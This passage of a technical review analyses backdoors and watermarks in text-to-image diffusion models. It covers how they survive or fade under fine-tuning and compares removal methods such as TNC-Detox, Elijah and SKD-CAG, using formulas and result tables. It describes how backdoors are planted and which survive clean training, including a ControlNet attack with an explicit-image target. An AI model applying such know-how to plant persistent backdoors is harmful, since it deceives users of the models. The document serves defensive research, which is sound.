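| | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 98.1% |
| | 20,000 | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |

The LoRA runs taught the model a cartoon style from about 1,200 captioned pictures, at a learning rate of 0.0001. If the researchers kept the one-image batch of the Diffusers example, each picture was used fewer than two times in 2,000 steps. That was enough to reduce WatermarkDM detection from 88 per cent to zero, the strongest result in favour of gradual erosion. Detection also fell faster at higher ranks. After 200 steps, it was 74.2 per cent with rank 20, 68.4 with rank 80, 48.3 with rank 320 and 13.8 with rank 640. A higher rank lets training move the weights in more directions at once, which fits both the simplified model and Hydra's better survival under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

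AquaLoRA faded much faster than WatermarkDM, although both were embedded in the denoiser. This is probably because AquaLoRA marks every generated picture, so fine-tuning on unmarked pictures directly trains the model to drop the mark, whereas WatermarkDM's mark depends on a trigger that the training captions lack and fades only as a side effect.

However, a watermark in every picture can survive fine-tuning. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* also covers image generators that take no text, trained from scratch on data in which every picture carried a 64-bit string. Before fine-tuning, 99.9 per cent of the bits were correct. Afterwards the figure was between 98.7 and 99.8 per cent, depending on the dataset. A model evidently retains the watermark better when it learns it during its original training than when the watermark is added later.

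### Why one trigger fades and another lasts

Continued training does not erase every triggered behaviour at the same speed. SleeperMark lost almost nothing in the runs that erased the other two marks. The SleeperMark paper attributes the difference to what the model learns during watermarking. WatermarkDM teaches the model a single picture for a single prompt, which it memorises like any other subject, and new subjects then compete for the same limited capacity. SleeperMark places its trigger in front of thousands of different prompts and always teaches the model the same small change to the picture. The paper hypothesises that a trigger whose effect does not depend on the content would weaken less when the content of the training data changes.

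To examine this, they fine-tuned the whole watermarked model on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, and compared two sets of weight changes. For each layer $l$ they computed

$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{j=1}^{N_l}\frac{\Delta^{ft}_{l,j}}{\Delta^{w}_{l,j}}$$

where $\Delta^{w}_{l,j}$ is how far watermarking moved weight $j$, $\Delta^{ft}_{l,j}$ is how far the later fine-tuning moved it, and $N_l$ is the number of weights in the layer. A negative value means that fine-tuning partly reversed the watermarking. In SleeperMark, the reversals fell mainly in layers that watermarking had barely changed, so the layers that matter most to the mark kept it.

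This is reasonable supporting evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Dividing by a very small $\Delta^{w}$ produces large positive or negative values whenever fine-tuning changes the weight even slightly, so some of the concentration in little-changed layers would appear for any watermark. The explanation also comes from the designers of the best-performing scheme, who developed it after seeing the problem with the others.

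Their test on DeepFloyd-IF is easier to interpret. This generator has a base module that draws a small picture and further modules that enlarge it. The researchers put SleeperMark in the first enlarging module and WatermarkDM in the base module. Fine-tuning the base module with LoRA barely affected SleeperMark, but WatermarkDM did not reliably survive it. SleeperMark also held up when they fine-tuned its own module.

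### Two results for the same watermark

The rapid loss of WatermarkDM seems to contradict the earlier test in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, in which the trigger still produced an altered version of the watermark picture after DreamBooth. Some of the contradiction comes from how the watermark's survival is measured, since a person may recognise a distorted picture that fails a threshold that allows only one false match in a million.

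The DreamBooth figures are also less conclusive than the LoRA ones. WatermarkDM detection fell to 19.6 per cent after 600 steps and stayed level, at 21.0 per cent after 1,000. These figures are averages over five training runs, each on a different subject. About a fifth of the pictures may have kept the mark in every run, or one run may have preserved it almost completely while the other four lost it. Either way, the mark had not disappeared, which is compatible with the earlier result.

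The strength of the original watermark matters too. The 2023 researchers penalised changes to the model's weights when they planted the picture. With no penalty, ordinary pictures deteriorated badly, and with too large a penalty the trigger stopped working. Any watermark of this type is therefore a compromise, and teams that choose different penalties will produce watermarks of different strength. The 2023 paper lists sensitivity to customised fine-tuning among its open problems.

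### Clean fine-tuning as a defence for ControlNet

The watermark studies treat fine-tuning as a threat to the hidden behaviour, but researchers have also tried it as a defence against backdoors in ControlNet. ControlNet is an add-on network that adjusts the denoiser's output to follow a guide image, such as an outline drawing, without retraining the denoiser.

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted a backdoor in this add-on while leaving Stable Diffusion itself frozen. The trigger was a small logo in the corner of the guide image, and the target was a fixed explicit picture. Each training set had 1,000 images, either celebrity faces or photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object. They trained for up to 100 passes over the data, about 12,500 steps in batches of eight, and stopped early if the ASR on validation images reached 100 per cent. A picture counted as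 a success only if a classifier judged it explicit and it closely resembled the target.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ASR depended on the share of poisoned images:

| Data | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Celebrity faces | 64% | 96% | 96% |

An expanded version of the study adds the defence, which Papernotes summarises in *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*. The researchers kept Stable Diffusion frozen and fine-tuned the poisoned ControlNet on trusted images at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate used in the attack. The ASR fell from 96 to 25 per cent on faces, but only from 100 to 93 per cent on ImageNet. The starting figures match those of the models with 5 per cent poisoning. The summary does not give the number of steps, but if the attack's limit of 100 passes also applied to the defence, the run lasted at most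 about 12,500 steps.

Papernotes attributes the difference to the variety of the data. Face pictures resemble one another, so their gradients point in similar directions and consistently overwrite the backdoor, while the gradients from ImageNet pictures partly cancel out. In the simplified model, a narrow dataset mainly affects a few directions, and the backdoor fades quickly if it lies along them. But this explanation rests on one pair of datasets that differ in much more than variety, and it is just as plausible that a varied dataset would remove the backdoor faster, since it affects more directions. The fall on ImageNet also amounts to seven failures in only 100 test pictures.

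The defence fine-tuned the weights that held the backdoor, and in that respect it is more relevant to the studio than the watermark tests are. However, its trigger was in a guide image rather than the prompt, which limits the comparison. Even in the successful case, a quarter of the triggered images still produced the explicit picture.

### How far the declines went

A decline is useful to the studio only if it ends near the level of a clean model, which would almost never draw these targets. Most of the runs did not fall that far. Hydra weakened but remained active, and the ControlNet backdoor kept an ASR of 25 per cent in the better case. In the BadT2I persistence test, the patch was still largely in place after 10,000 steps on ordinary captions.

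WatermarkDM's detections fell to zero, the level of a clean model, after 2,000 steps of LoRA at every rank and after 1,000 steps of ControlNet training. A strict threshold can give zero detections even when part of a watermark remains. For example, an AquaLoRA picture with 40 of 48 bits correct counts as unmarked, although chance would very rarely produce so many. But the loss was also visible in WatermarkDM's watermark picture, which became unrecognisable after about 800 steps in a separate LoRA run at rank 10.

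However, the successful runs used LoRA and ControlNet, which normally leave the original weights unchanged, so detaching the added parts would bring the mark back. In the ControlNet test, the researchers also looked for the WatermarkDM mark while giving the model a blank outline drawing. This acts as an instruction to draw no outlines, which may itself suppress a detailed picture. DreamBooth retrained all the denoiser's weights, and about a fifth of the detections remained. But its learning rate was only 0.000005, a twentieth of the LoRA rate, so the comparison does not show that LoRA is better at removing backdoors.

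The test also has to cover image quality, but SleeperMark reports no FID after fine-tuning for the runs in which WatermarkDM disappeared. Before those runs, the watermarked model's FID was already worse than that of unaltered Stable Diffusion, at 19.07 against 16.24. Fine-tuning a model to draw cartoons would raise its FID on ordinary photographs anyway, so a higher score alone would not have shown that removing the watermark caused the damage.

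They did examine quality in one DreamBooth experiment. DreamBooth normally includes a second loss term that makes the model keep drawing varied members of the subject's class, such as other dogs when it learns one particular corgi. Without that term, the SleeperMark message faded much faster, but after 600 steps the model could only repeat the few photographs it was trained on. An owner can dismiss this result because a thief gains nothing from a ruined model, but it matters to a studio that wants to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model and keep using it.

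Neither the Hydra nor the SleeperMark tests include a clean model put through the same fine-tuning, so they don't separate the side effects of removing a backdoor from the ordinary effects of training. *When the World Lies* (2026) includes this control, but it studies world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions so that a controller can train inside them. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored world model and a clean one on clean data, trained a new controller in each, and recorded each controller's score with and without the trigger.

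| Data | Learning rate | Backdoored model, no trigger → trigger | Clean model, no trigger → trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Limited | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

At the two lower rates, the trigger still ruined the controller's performance. At the highest rate, the gap between triggered and untriggered scores closed, but the clean model's score collapsed as well, and with limited data both models were nearly useless. A defender who looked only at the gap in that last row would conclude that the backdoor was gone. In the third row, the backdoored model scored much higher and outperformed the clean one, which suggests that results at this learning rate vary greatly from run to run.

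## The view that the content of the training data matters more than its length

In the BadT2I persistence test, the patch backdoor survived 10,000 training steps on ordinary captions but disappeared quickly when the captions contained the trigger. Researchers who design removal methods build on this result. In their view, a short run on examples that set off the backdoor, each paired with a clean model's output, removes a backdoor that thousands of clean steps do not. If they are right, the studio would do better to find one suspicious prompt than to train for another week on its own pictures.

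### Why a triggered example counts for more

The linear model of forgetting gives a sense of how large the difference could be. In that model, a backdoor fades at a rate that depends on how strongly the training data exercise the weights behind it. Suppose that every training example is now the same triggered prompt, with features $x_{\text{trig}}$, and that each comes with the correct output. After $n$ training steps, the backdoor's contribution to the output for that prompt is

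$$x_{\text{trig}} \cdot d_n = \left(1-\eta\lVert x_{\text{trig}}\rVert^2\right)^n\,(x_{\text{trig}} \cdot d_0)$$

As before, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $d_0$ and $d_n$ are the differences between the backdoored and clean weights at the start and after $n$ steps. With clean data, part of the backdoor could lie in directions that training never reaches, but here the backdoor's whole contribution shrinks at every step. In the invented example of clean training, the backdoor lost 0.01 per cent of its remaining strength per step and took about 46,000 steps to fall to 1 per cent. If it loses 10 per cent per step, it takes 44 steps.

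If only a share $p$ of the examples contain the trigger, and the others don't change the relevant weights, the loss per step is multiplied by $p$.

The formula covers a single prompt. Correcting that prompt helps others with the same trigger only to the extent that their features overlap with its own, so the designers of a removal method have to show that the correction carries over to them. They also have to supply an input that sets off the backdoor and the correct output for that input, both of which clean fine-tuning lacks. Removal methods differ mainly in where these come from.

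### Fifty training steps from one suspicious prompt

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, who are a different team from the designers of Hydra, EvilEdit and SleeperMark, start from a single prompt. They imagine a company that downloads a backdoored model without knowing it, fine-tunes the model on its own data and sells access to it. An auditor, who cannot see the weights, examines the noise predictions that the model makes while it generates pictures. The auditor looks for sudden changes between neighbouring denoising steps:

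$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t(c)$ is the noise that the model predicts at denoising step $t$ for prompt $c$. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. On ordinary prompts this quantity stays stable, while on triggered prompts it jumps at certain denoising steps. The auditor passes the suspicious prompt and the abnormal denoising steps to the company, which then repairs the model with a method called TNC-Detox:

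1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, expands the suspicious prompt into 100 variants. It may add objects, scenery or events before or after the original text, but it has to keep the original word for word. The trigger therefore survives in every variant, although nobody knows which words it consists of.
2. For each variant, a separate reference model draws one picture and the backdoored model draws another.
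3. At each training step, the program picks some variants and a denoising step from the abnormal range, and mixes the same random noise into both pictures of each pair.
4. The program updates the backdoored model's weights to lower a loss with two terms.

The reference term is

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},\,t,\,c_p) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_{\text{ref},t}$ is the noisy version of the reference model's picture, $c_p$ is the suspicious prompt or one of its variants, and $\epsilon$ is the noise. This is the ordinary training loss for a clean picture with a triggered caption. The decoupling term is

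$$L_{\text{decouple}} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $u$ is the noise prediction from the reference term and $v$ is the model's prediction for the noisy version of the backdoored model's own picture, at the same denoising step and with the same prompt. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$, which measures how closely the two predictions point in the same direction. The full loss is $L_{\text{ref}} + \lambda L_{\text{decouple}}$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1.

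The decoupling term is less intuitive than the reference term. Both pictures contain the same noise, so a working denoiser should make nearly the same prediction for both, and the cosine between the predictions should be close to 1. Training lowers this cosine while the reference term holds the prediction for the clean picture in place. As a result, when the prompt contains the trigger, the model gets worse at denoising a picture that contains the target and can no longer complete the attacker's picture. The researchers acknowledge that this can harm image quality, which is one reason they confine the training to the abnormal denoising steps.

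They trained for 50 steps with a batch size of 2 and a learning rate of 0.000005. That is 100 draws in total, so the model saw each variant about once. For backdoors that add a patch, training covered the first 20 per cent of the denoising process. For backdoors that swap objects, it covered the first 60 per cent. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
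|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character adds a patch | 100% | 0% | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence adds a patch | 100% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" draws a zebra | 46.8% | 4% | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation attack, dog becomes a dog toy | 92.9% | 2% | 54.80 | 35.11 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.89 | 42.40 |

The FID columns compare pictures from ordinary prompts with those of a clean model, so they are not on the same scale as the scores of about 13 that Zhai and colleagues reported. The average FID barely changed, but three of the four models got worse by between 4 and 8 points. The average stayed level only because the personalisation attack had damaged its model badly and the repair undid much of that damage. The EvilEdit row is also an easier test than it looks, because before any repair the trigger worked less than half the time, compared with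 100 per cent for the similar "beautiful cat" backdoor in the attack's own paper.

There is good evidence that the correction carries over to prompts outside the training set. All the training prompts came from one original, but the test set for each attack had 500 triggered prompts. When the researchers put up to five copies of the invisible character into one prompt, only about 0.1 per cent of the pictures showed the patch. The attack success rate stayed at zero as they varied the number of prompt variants from 10 to 200. The extra variants improved the pictures but were not necessary for removing the backdoor.

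### Concentrating on the affected denoising steps

Wang, Gu and colleagues ran the same procedure over the entire denoising process to see how much the choice of denoising steps matters. They used the BadT2I backdoor with the trigger sentence "I like this photo."

| Denoising steps covered | Training steps | ASR | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 100% | 41.19 |
| All | 50 | 41.8% | 44.73 |
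| All | 100 | 5.2% | 46.96 |
| All | 200 | 0.3% | 50.62 |
| First 20 per cent | 50 | 0% | 46.62 |

Length clearly matters here, since quadrupling the number of steps with suitable training data cut the ASR from 41.8 per cent to almost zero. But the extra steps made ordinary pictures worse, and the longest run was only 200 steps, whereas the patch largely survived 10,000 clean steps in the BadT2I persistence test.

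The narrower run may have been faster because it drew more examples from the relevant denoising steps. If the full run picks denoising steps evenly, only a fifth of its draws fall in the first 20 per cent of the process. It would then have about 20 useful draws after 50 training steps, 40 after 100 and 80 after 200, compared with 100 in the narrower run. By this rough count, the ASR falls steadily under either schedule as the number of examples that exercise the backdoor at those denoising steps rises.

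The researchers also have more direct evidence that these denoising steps matter. When they trained the BadT2I patch backdoor only on the last 40 per cent of the process, when the model adds fine detail, the ASR was zero. Training only on the earlier 60 per cent, when the layout takes shape, gave an ASR of 100 per cent. If a patch backdoor has to act early, training on late denoising steps cannot do much to remove it.

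The decoupling term's contribution is less clear. Without it, 50 steps with triggered captions and clean pictures reduced the average ASR only to 39.2 per cent. That is still a large fall for 100 draws, and the researchers do not report results from a longer run. The term may be essential, or it may only speed up a removal that longer training would have completed without it.

They also did not test ordinary clean fine-tuning on their backdoored models. The comparison between 50 targeted steps and thousands of clean ones therefore relies on a different team's test of the same attack, which used a different measure of success.

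### Elijah and the failure of ordinary fine-tuning

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison earlier, within a single experiment, though on a simpler kind of model. It mainly used image generators that take no prompt and turn random noise into, for example, a face. The attacker adds a trigger pattern, such as a white square or a stop sign, to the starting noise, and the model then produces a fixed target picture, such as a hat.

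They assumed that the defender has the weights but knows nothing about the attack, so the defender first has to reconstruct the trigger. A network that predicts noise should give predictions that average out to zero when the input is pure random noise. In a backdoored network, adding the trigger to the input shifts the average output in the direction of the trigger. The defender therefore looks for a pattern $\tau$ that produces such a shift, by minimising

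$$\text{Loss}_\tau = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert$$

where $M$ is the network, $T$ is the first denoising step and $\lambda$, which has a different meaning here from the one in TNC-Detox, is 0.5. This needs no pictures.

The defender then trains the network with three terms:

$$\text{Loss} = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau) - M_f(\epsilon)\rVert + \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert M_\theta(\epsilon) - M_f(\epsilon)\rVert + \text{Loss}_{\text{dm}}$$

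$M_f$ is a frozen copy of the backdoored network, $M_\theta$ is the copy being trained, and $\text{Loss}_{\text{dm}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean images. The first term trains $M_\theta$ to respond to triggered noise as $M_f$ responds to the same noise without the trigger. The second term keeps $M_\theta$'s response to ordinary noise unchanged. The backdoored model can supply the correct output because it still behaves properly when the trigger is absent.

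An and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning of a backdoored model on a tenth of the clean training data. The attack success rate stayed close to 100 per cent over the roughly 40 epochs (passes over the data) they plotted, while their own method brought it to zero within 5. The results were the same for three combinations of trigger and target, all planted with one attack, BadDiffusion. Forty passes over a tenth of the data use as many images as four passes over all of it, so this was a moderately long clean run. They do not give its learning rate, which could have changed the outcome.

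Across 296 backdoored models and three attacks, the attack success rate fell by 99 per cent on average and FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, rose by 3 per cent. FID rose by 17 per cent in two groups of models and fell by 31 per cent in another. The method worked equally well when the clean pictures came from the backdoored model itself, so a defender with no data could still use it.

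In one side experiment, the researchers left out the ordinary loss on clean pictures, and 20 updates were enough to stop the true trigger from working. But when they searched for triggers again, they found a different pattern that still produced the target. This suggests caution about very short removal runs, because training against a trigger can disable it without removing the association behind it, and a test with the original trigger would not detect that association. Many more updates could have solved the problem, but the researchers expected them to harm ordinary pictures, so they restored the clean loss instead.

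They also gave simulated attackers full knowledge of the method. These attackers added the removal loss to their own training but failed to plant a working backdoor, because planting a backdoor and removing it are contradictory goals.

### Pruning with few clean samples

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the same kind of model and trigger but removed the backdoor mainly by pruning, or deleting parts of the network. Because a working trigger makes all the generated pictures look alike, the method finds the trigger by searching for a noise pattern that reduces their variety. An additional penalty rules out patterns that merely produce blank or noisy pictures.

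They then estimate how important each channel is. A channel is a group of weights that the network uses together to compute one feature. For channel $i$, with weights $\theta_{ik}$, the score is

$$I(\theta_i) = \sum_k \Big|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>\mathcal{T}} \nabla_{\theta_{ik}} L_t\,\Big|$$

where $L_t$ is the loss at denoising step $t$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is a threshold that restricts the sum to the noisiest denoising steps. The score approximates how much the loss would change if the channel were missing. They compute it once with clean inputs and once with triggered inputs, and delete the 1 to 2 per cent of channels where the gap is largest.

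Fine-tuning follows the pruning and runs for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002, on only 3,000 to 6,000 pictures that the backdoored model generated. The loss adds a term that keeps the pruned model close to the unpruned one on clean inputs to the ordinary noise prediction loss. In this design, the pruning removes the backdoor, and the clean fine-tuning restores the model's ability to generate ordinary pictures.

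Knowing the trigger made it possible to remove the backdoors by deleting far fewer channels. A general pruning method, which removes the channels that matter least for ordinary pictures, also eliminated the backdoors, but it had to delete 7 to 13 per cent of the channels in most models. FID rose by 4.4 to 8.5 points with general pruning and by 2.8 to 4.1 with the targeted version. ASR fell by the same amount with both methods in every group of models, which suggests that both reduced it to roughly zero.

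Jiang and colleagues also report that when they pruned scattered individual weights instead of whole channels, backdoors tended to come back during fine-tuning. The view that fine-tuning wears a backdoor away doesn't obviously explain this result. Clean training can apparently rebuild a damaged backdoor as well as weaken an intact one, perhaps because the weights that survived pruning still encode most of it.

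The two teams got different results with Elijah. An and colleagues detected every model backdoored by VillanDiffusion. When Jiang and colleagues ran Elijah against the same attack, it misclassified many models in two of the four groups, and its reconstructed triggers produced the target at most 12 per cent of the time. Each team was evaluating its own method, so neither is neutral. An exact trigger may not be necessary, however. The reconstructed patterns in the Elijah experiments usually differed from the real ones, and the pruning in Diff-Cleanse still worked when the reconstructed trigger was weak.

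### Removal when the trigger is known

Elijah's way of obtaining the correct output also works for prompts. If the owner knows the trigger, the backdoored model can show what it draws without it. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, used this idea on BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, SKD-CAG, runs two copies of the backdoored denoiser. The "teacher" receives a clean prompt, and the "student" receives the same prompt with the trigger. Training moves the student's noise prediction and its cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture, toward the teacher's:

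$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

Both terms are mean squared differences, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The attention term needs a map for the trigger word, which the teacher lacks, so the researchers tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the word's influence across the picture; a blank map, which suppresses it; and the map of a random word. People then looked at the pictures from 100 triggered prompts and counted those without the backdoor's effect.

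| Method | Epochs | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures with triggered captions | 200 | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure | 400 | 20% | 59% |
| SKD, without the attention term | 75 | 97% | 90% |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 75 | 100% | 85% |
| SKD-CAG, blank map | 75 | 98% | 93% |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 75 | 45% | 76% |

With 100 prompts, a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The differences between 97, 98 and 100 per cent could easily be due to chance, so the noise prediction term may be responsible for most of the patch's removal. A run that used only the attention term removed nothing.

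Training on clean pictures with triggered captions uses essentially only the reference term of the TNC-Detox loss. That term left an average ASR of 39.2 per cent after 50 steps, but in this much longer run it removed 97 per cent of the patches. Correct examples of the triggered prompt therefore seem sufficient to remove the patch backdoor if training is long enough. They worked less well for the style backdoor, and the image quality score fell from 0.70 to 0.64, whereas SKD-CAG with a blank map left it at 0.72.

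SKD-CAG is better evidence that content matters than that a few steps are enough. It used 10,000 captioned images from COCO. If an epoch is one pass over all of them, its 75 epochs would process 750,000 prompts, almost six times the number of images in the BadT2I object-swap attack. The paper does not give the batch size or define an epoch precisely, so the run may have been much shorter.

Another SKD-CAG experiment gave the attention term more weight at the noisier denoising steps, which improved the pictures slightly but left some of the backdoor in place. This seems to conflict with the finding that training should concentrate on those steps, but the SKD-CAG weighting only reduced the attention term at the other steps, while TNC-Detox moved all of its training examples into the affected range.

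*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers, proposes an alternative that involves no long training. The method compares the denoiser's internal representations of clean and triggered pictures and averages the difference to get a signature of the patch. When a region of a new picture resembles that signature, the method blends in the clean version there and smooths the edges. It removed the patch from all of more than 100 test pictures. It only partly corrected the black-and-white style, because a change that covers the whole picture leaves no particular region to correct. The researchers give no figure for this partial correction.

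Going by its equations, this method changes the image as it is being generated but not the model's weights, so the backdoor would remain for anyone who runs the model without the correction.

### Longer training with the wrong lesson

Concept erasure, the weakest method in the SKD-CAG comparison, shows that an input containing the trigger is not enough. Its designers meant it to make a model forget, for example, an artist's style, by training it to steer away from whatever a given phrase normally produces. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues applied it to the trigger of the patch backdoor for three lengths of time:

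| Epochs | Patch removed | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 0.591 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.584 |
| 600 | 13% | 0.588 |

Tripling the length of the run did not help. Removal stayed low, and its drop from 20 to 13 per cent is within the range of chance for 100 prompts, so it does not show that longer training made removal worse. The true effect may be even smaller, because the researchers do not report how often the patch failed to appear before fine-tuning. The untreated model scored 0.650, so all three runs also made the pictures worse.

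The likely reason is that concept erasure pushes the model away from the triggered output without giving it a correct one. The tests of TNC-Detox included a related method, UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention weights so that the trigger phrase means nothing. UCE cut the ASR of the EvilEdit backdoor from 46.8 to 0.6 per cent, but FID on ordinary prompts rose from 36.28 to 112.40. The trigger was "beautiful dog", so erasing its meaning also removed part of what the model had learned about dogs. UCE barely affected the personalisation backdoor, which still worked 91.4 per cent of the time.

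### What the owner would need to have

The main objection to targeted removal is that each method starts from something the owner may not have.

| Method | What sets off the backdoor | Where the correct output comes from | Type of trigger tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNC-Detox | One suspicious prompt | A separate reference model | Words in the prompt |
| Elijah | A trigger reconstructed from the weights | The backdoored model without the trigger | Pattern in the noise |
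| Diff-Cleanse | A trigger reconstructed from the weights | Pruning, then the backdoored model on clean inputs | Pattern in the noise |
| SKD-CAG | The trigger, or part of it | The backdoored model without the trigger | Words in the prompt |
| Spatial attention unlearning | The trigger | The backdoored model without the trigger | Words in the prompt |

Elijah and Diff-Cleanse have the fewest requirements because they need only the weights, which the studio has, and generate their own pictures. But they search for a trigger pattern in continuous noise, whereas the studio's risk is a trigger word or phrase in a prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues make this point about Elijah when they explain why text triggers need a different defence.

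They respond to the problem of the unknown trigger by arguing that knowing part of it is enough. In one test, the full trigger was the phrase "New Trigger". Training against "New" alone removed 99 per cent of the patches, and training against "Trigger" alone removed 95 per cent. This helps only if the owner has a rough idea of the trigger.

An owner who knows the trigger can also delete it from every prompt before the model receives it, which takes less computation than retraining. Neither of the 2025 papers compares its method with such a filter. Retraining still makes sense for an owner who wants to pass the weights on to others. It may also protect against prompts that a filter would miss, since Liu and Zhang found that fragments of a trigger and similar words could often produce the target too.

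SKD-CAG also assumes that the trigger has no meaning, so that removing it leaves the rest of the prompt intact. That is true of an invisible character but not of "beautiful dog". Wang, Gu and colleagues criticise methods that depend on finding the trigger because erasing a meaningful phrase can destroy the ordinary concept along with the backdoor, whereas a reference picture of a real dog teaches the model what the phrase should mean.

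TNC-Detox does not require identifying the trigger, but it does need a suspicious prompt, so someone must use the trigger while the auditor is watching. If the attacker waits, the detector has nothing to flag. The detector can also miss a triggered prompt or flag an innocent one, and the researchers do not report how starting the repair from an innocent prompt affects the model.

It also needs a reference model, and an owner with a trustworthy model of equal quality could use that one instead. Wang, Gu and colleagues reply that the owner would then lose the abilities it had added through its own fine-tuning. They also argue that the reference model does not have to be safe in general, as long as it behaves normally on the suspicious prompt, which a person can check by looking at a few pictures.

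Their main experiments don't really test this reply, because the reference was the clean version of the model they had backdoored, Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a more informative second set, they repaired backdoored copies of SDXL, a larger and newer model, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference. The ASR fell from 100 per cent to zero for both patch backdoors, from 65.1 to 5.5 per cent for EvilEdit and from 98.6 to 2.5 per cent for the personalisation attack. FID on ordinary prompts rose by between 0.1 and 6.4 points, so an older and weaker reference was good enough to largely remove the backdoors with a modest loss of image quality.

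The researchers also checked whether the repaired Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still imitate artistic styles. Its success rate fell from 94 to 91 per cent for Van Gogh, from 82 to 80 for Picasso and from 64 to 61 for Japanese woodblock prints. The original model already had these abilities, however, and the researchers did not test whether an ability added through fine-tuning would survive the repair, which a studio with its own trained style would want to know.

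None of the five methods has been tested on a trigger defined by the prompt's meaning, such as SemBD's cat that chases a butterfly in a yard. SKD-CAG would have no clean version of that prompt to learn from, because the whole description is the trigger. TNC-Detox could in principle still use a reference picture of the cat. But its language model would add new objects and events to the prompt, and some of these variants might not activate the backdoor, because SemBD trains it to respond only to close matches.

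## Why some backdoors fade and others last

A fixed watermark picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4 disappeared within 2,000 fine-tuning steps, while a corner patch in the same model largely survived 10,000. Both results can be right because the runs differed in learning rate, training images, the weights updated and the method of inserting the backdoor. Researchers have tested only some of these differences separately, so the explanation is still partly conjecture.

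### The linear model in numbers

A toy version of the linear model of forgetting, with invented numbers, illustrates how much these settings can matter.

Let the model be a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, and let $E$ be the difference between the backdoored matrix and the clean one. With $S$ as the average of $xx^{T}$ over clean inputs (the earlier $\Sigma$), the difference after $n$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ follows the earlier formula, this time with the factor of 2 from the squared error written out:

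$$E_n = E_0\,(I - 2\eta S)^n$$

Each input has two entries. The first is 1 for every prompt, and the second measures how strongly the prompt resembles the trigger, with a value of 1 for a triggered prompt. The backdoor is entirely in the second column of $E_0$, so it adds nothing to the output when an input's second entry is 0. If that entry is 0 for every clean input, $E_0S$ is zero and training never changes the backdoor, regardless of the learning rate or the length of the run.

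Now suppose the clean inputs have small second entries, positive as often as negative, with a typical size of about 0.03 and an average square $s$ of 0.001. With $\eta$ at 0.05, $2\eta s$ is 0.0001, the same rate as in the earlier invented example, so the backdoor again halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to 1 per cent after about 46,000. At ten times the learning rate, it halves in about 690 steps and falls to 1 per cent after about 4,600.

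Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. Each step multiplies any error on ordinary content by $1 - 2\eta$, so the error grows once $\eta$ exceeds 1. Because of this limit, the backdoor in this example takes at least about 350 steps to halve. The overlap between the clean inputs and the trigger matters even more than the learning rate, because $s$ is an average square. If the clean inputs resembled the trigger a tenth as much, the backdoor would fade a hundred times more slowly.

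The toy model also shows how two sound tests of the same backdoor could give opposite results if they were run after different amounts of fine-tuning. Suppose a picture shows the target as long as the backdoor keeps at least half its original strength. At the lower learning rate, 61 per cent of the strength remains after 5,000 steps, so the ASR is still 100 per cent. After 10,000 steps, only 37 per cent remains, so the ASR is zero.

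Real declines are less abrupt, but some also speed up. When Qi and colleagues fully fine-tuned a WatermarkDM model on cartoon images, detection fell from 87.9 per cent to 71.6, 43.2, 17.9 and 0 per cent at intervals of 400 steps. The share of remaining detections lost rose from 19 per cent in the first interval to 40 in the second and 59 in the third. A slow early decline is therefore weak evidence of when a backdoor will stop working.

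### What the linear model leaves out

A real network's features change during training, unlike those of a linear model. Most image models are also trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak overlap with the trigger may not produce a proportionally weak correction. Gradient noise also moves weights that a linear model would leave unchanged.

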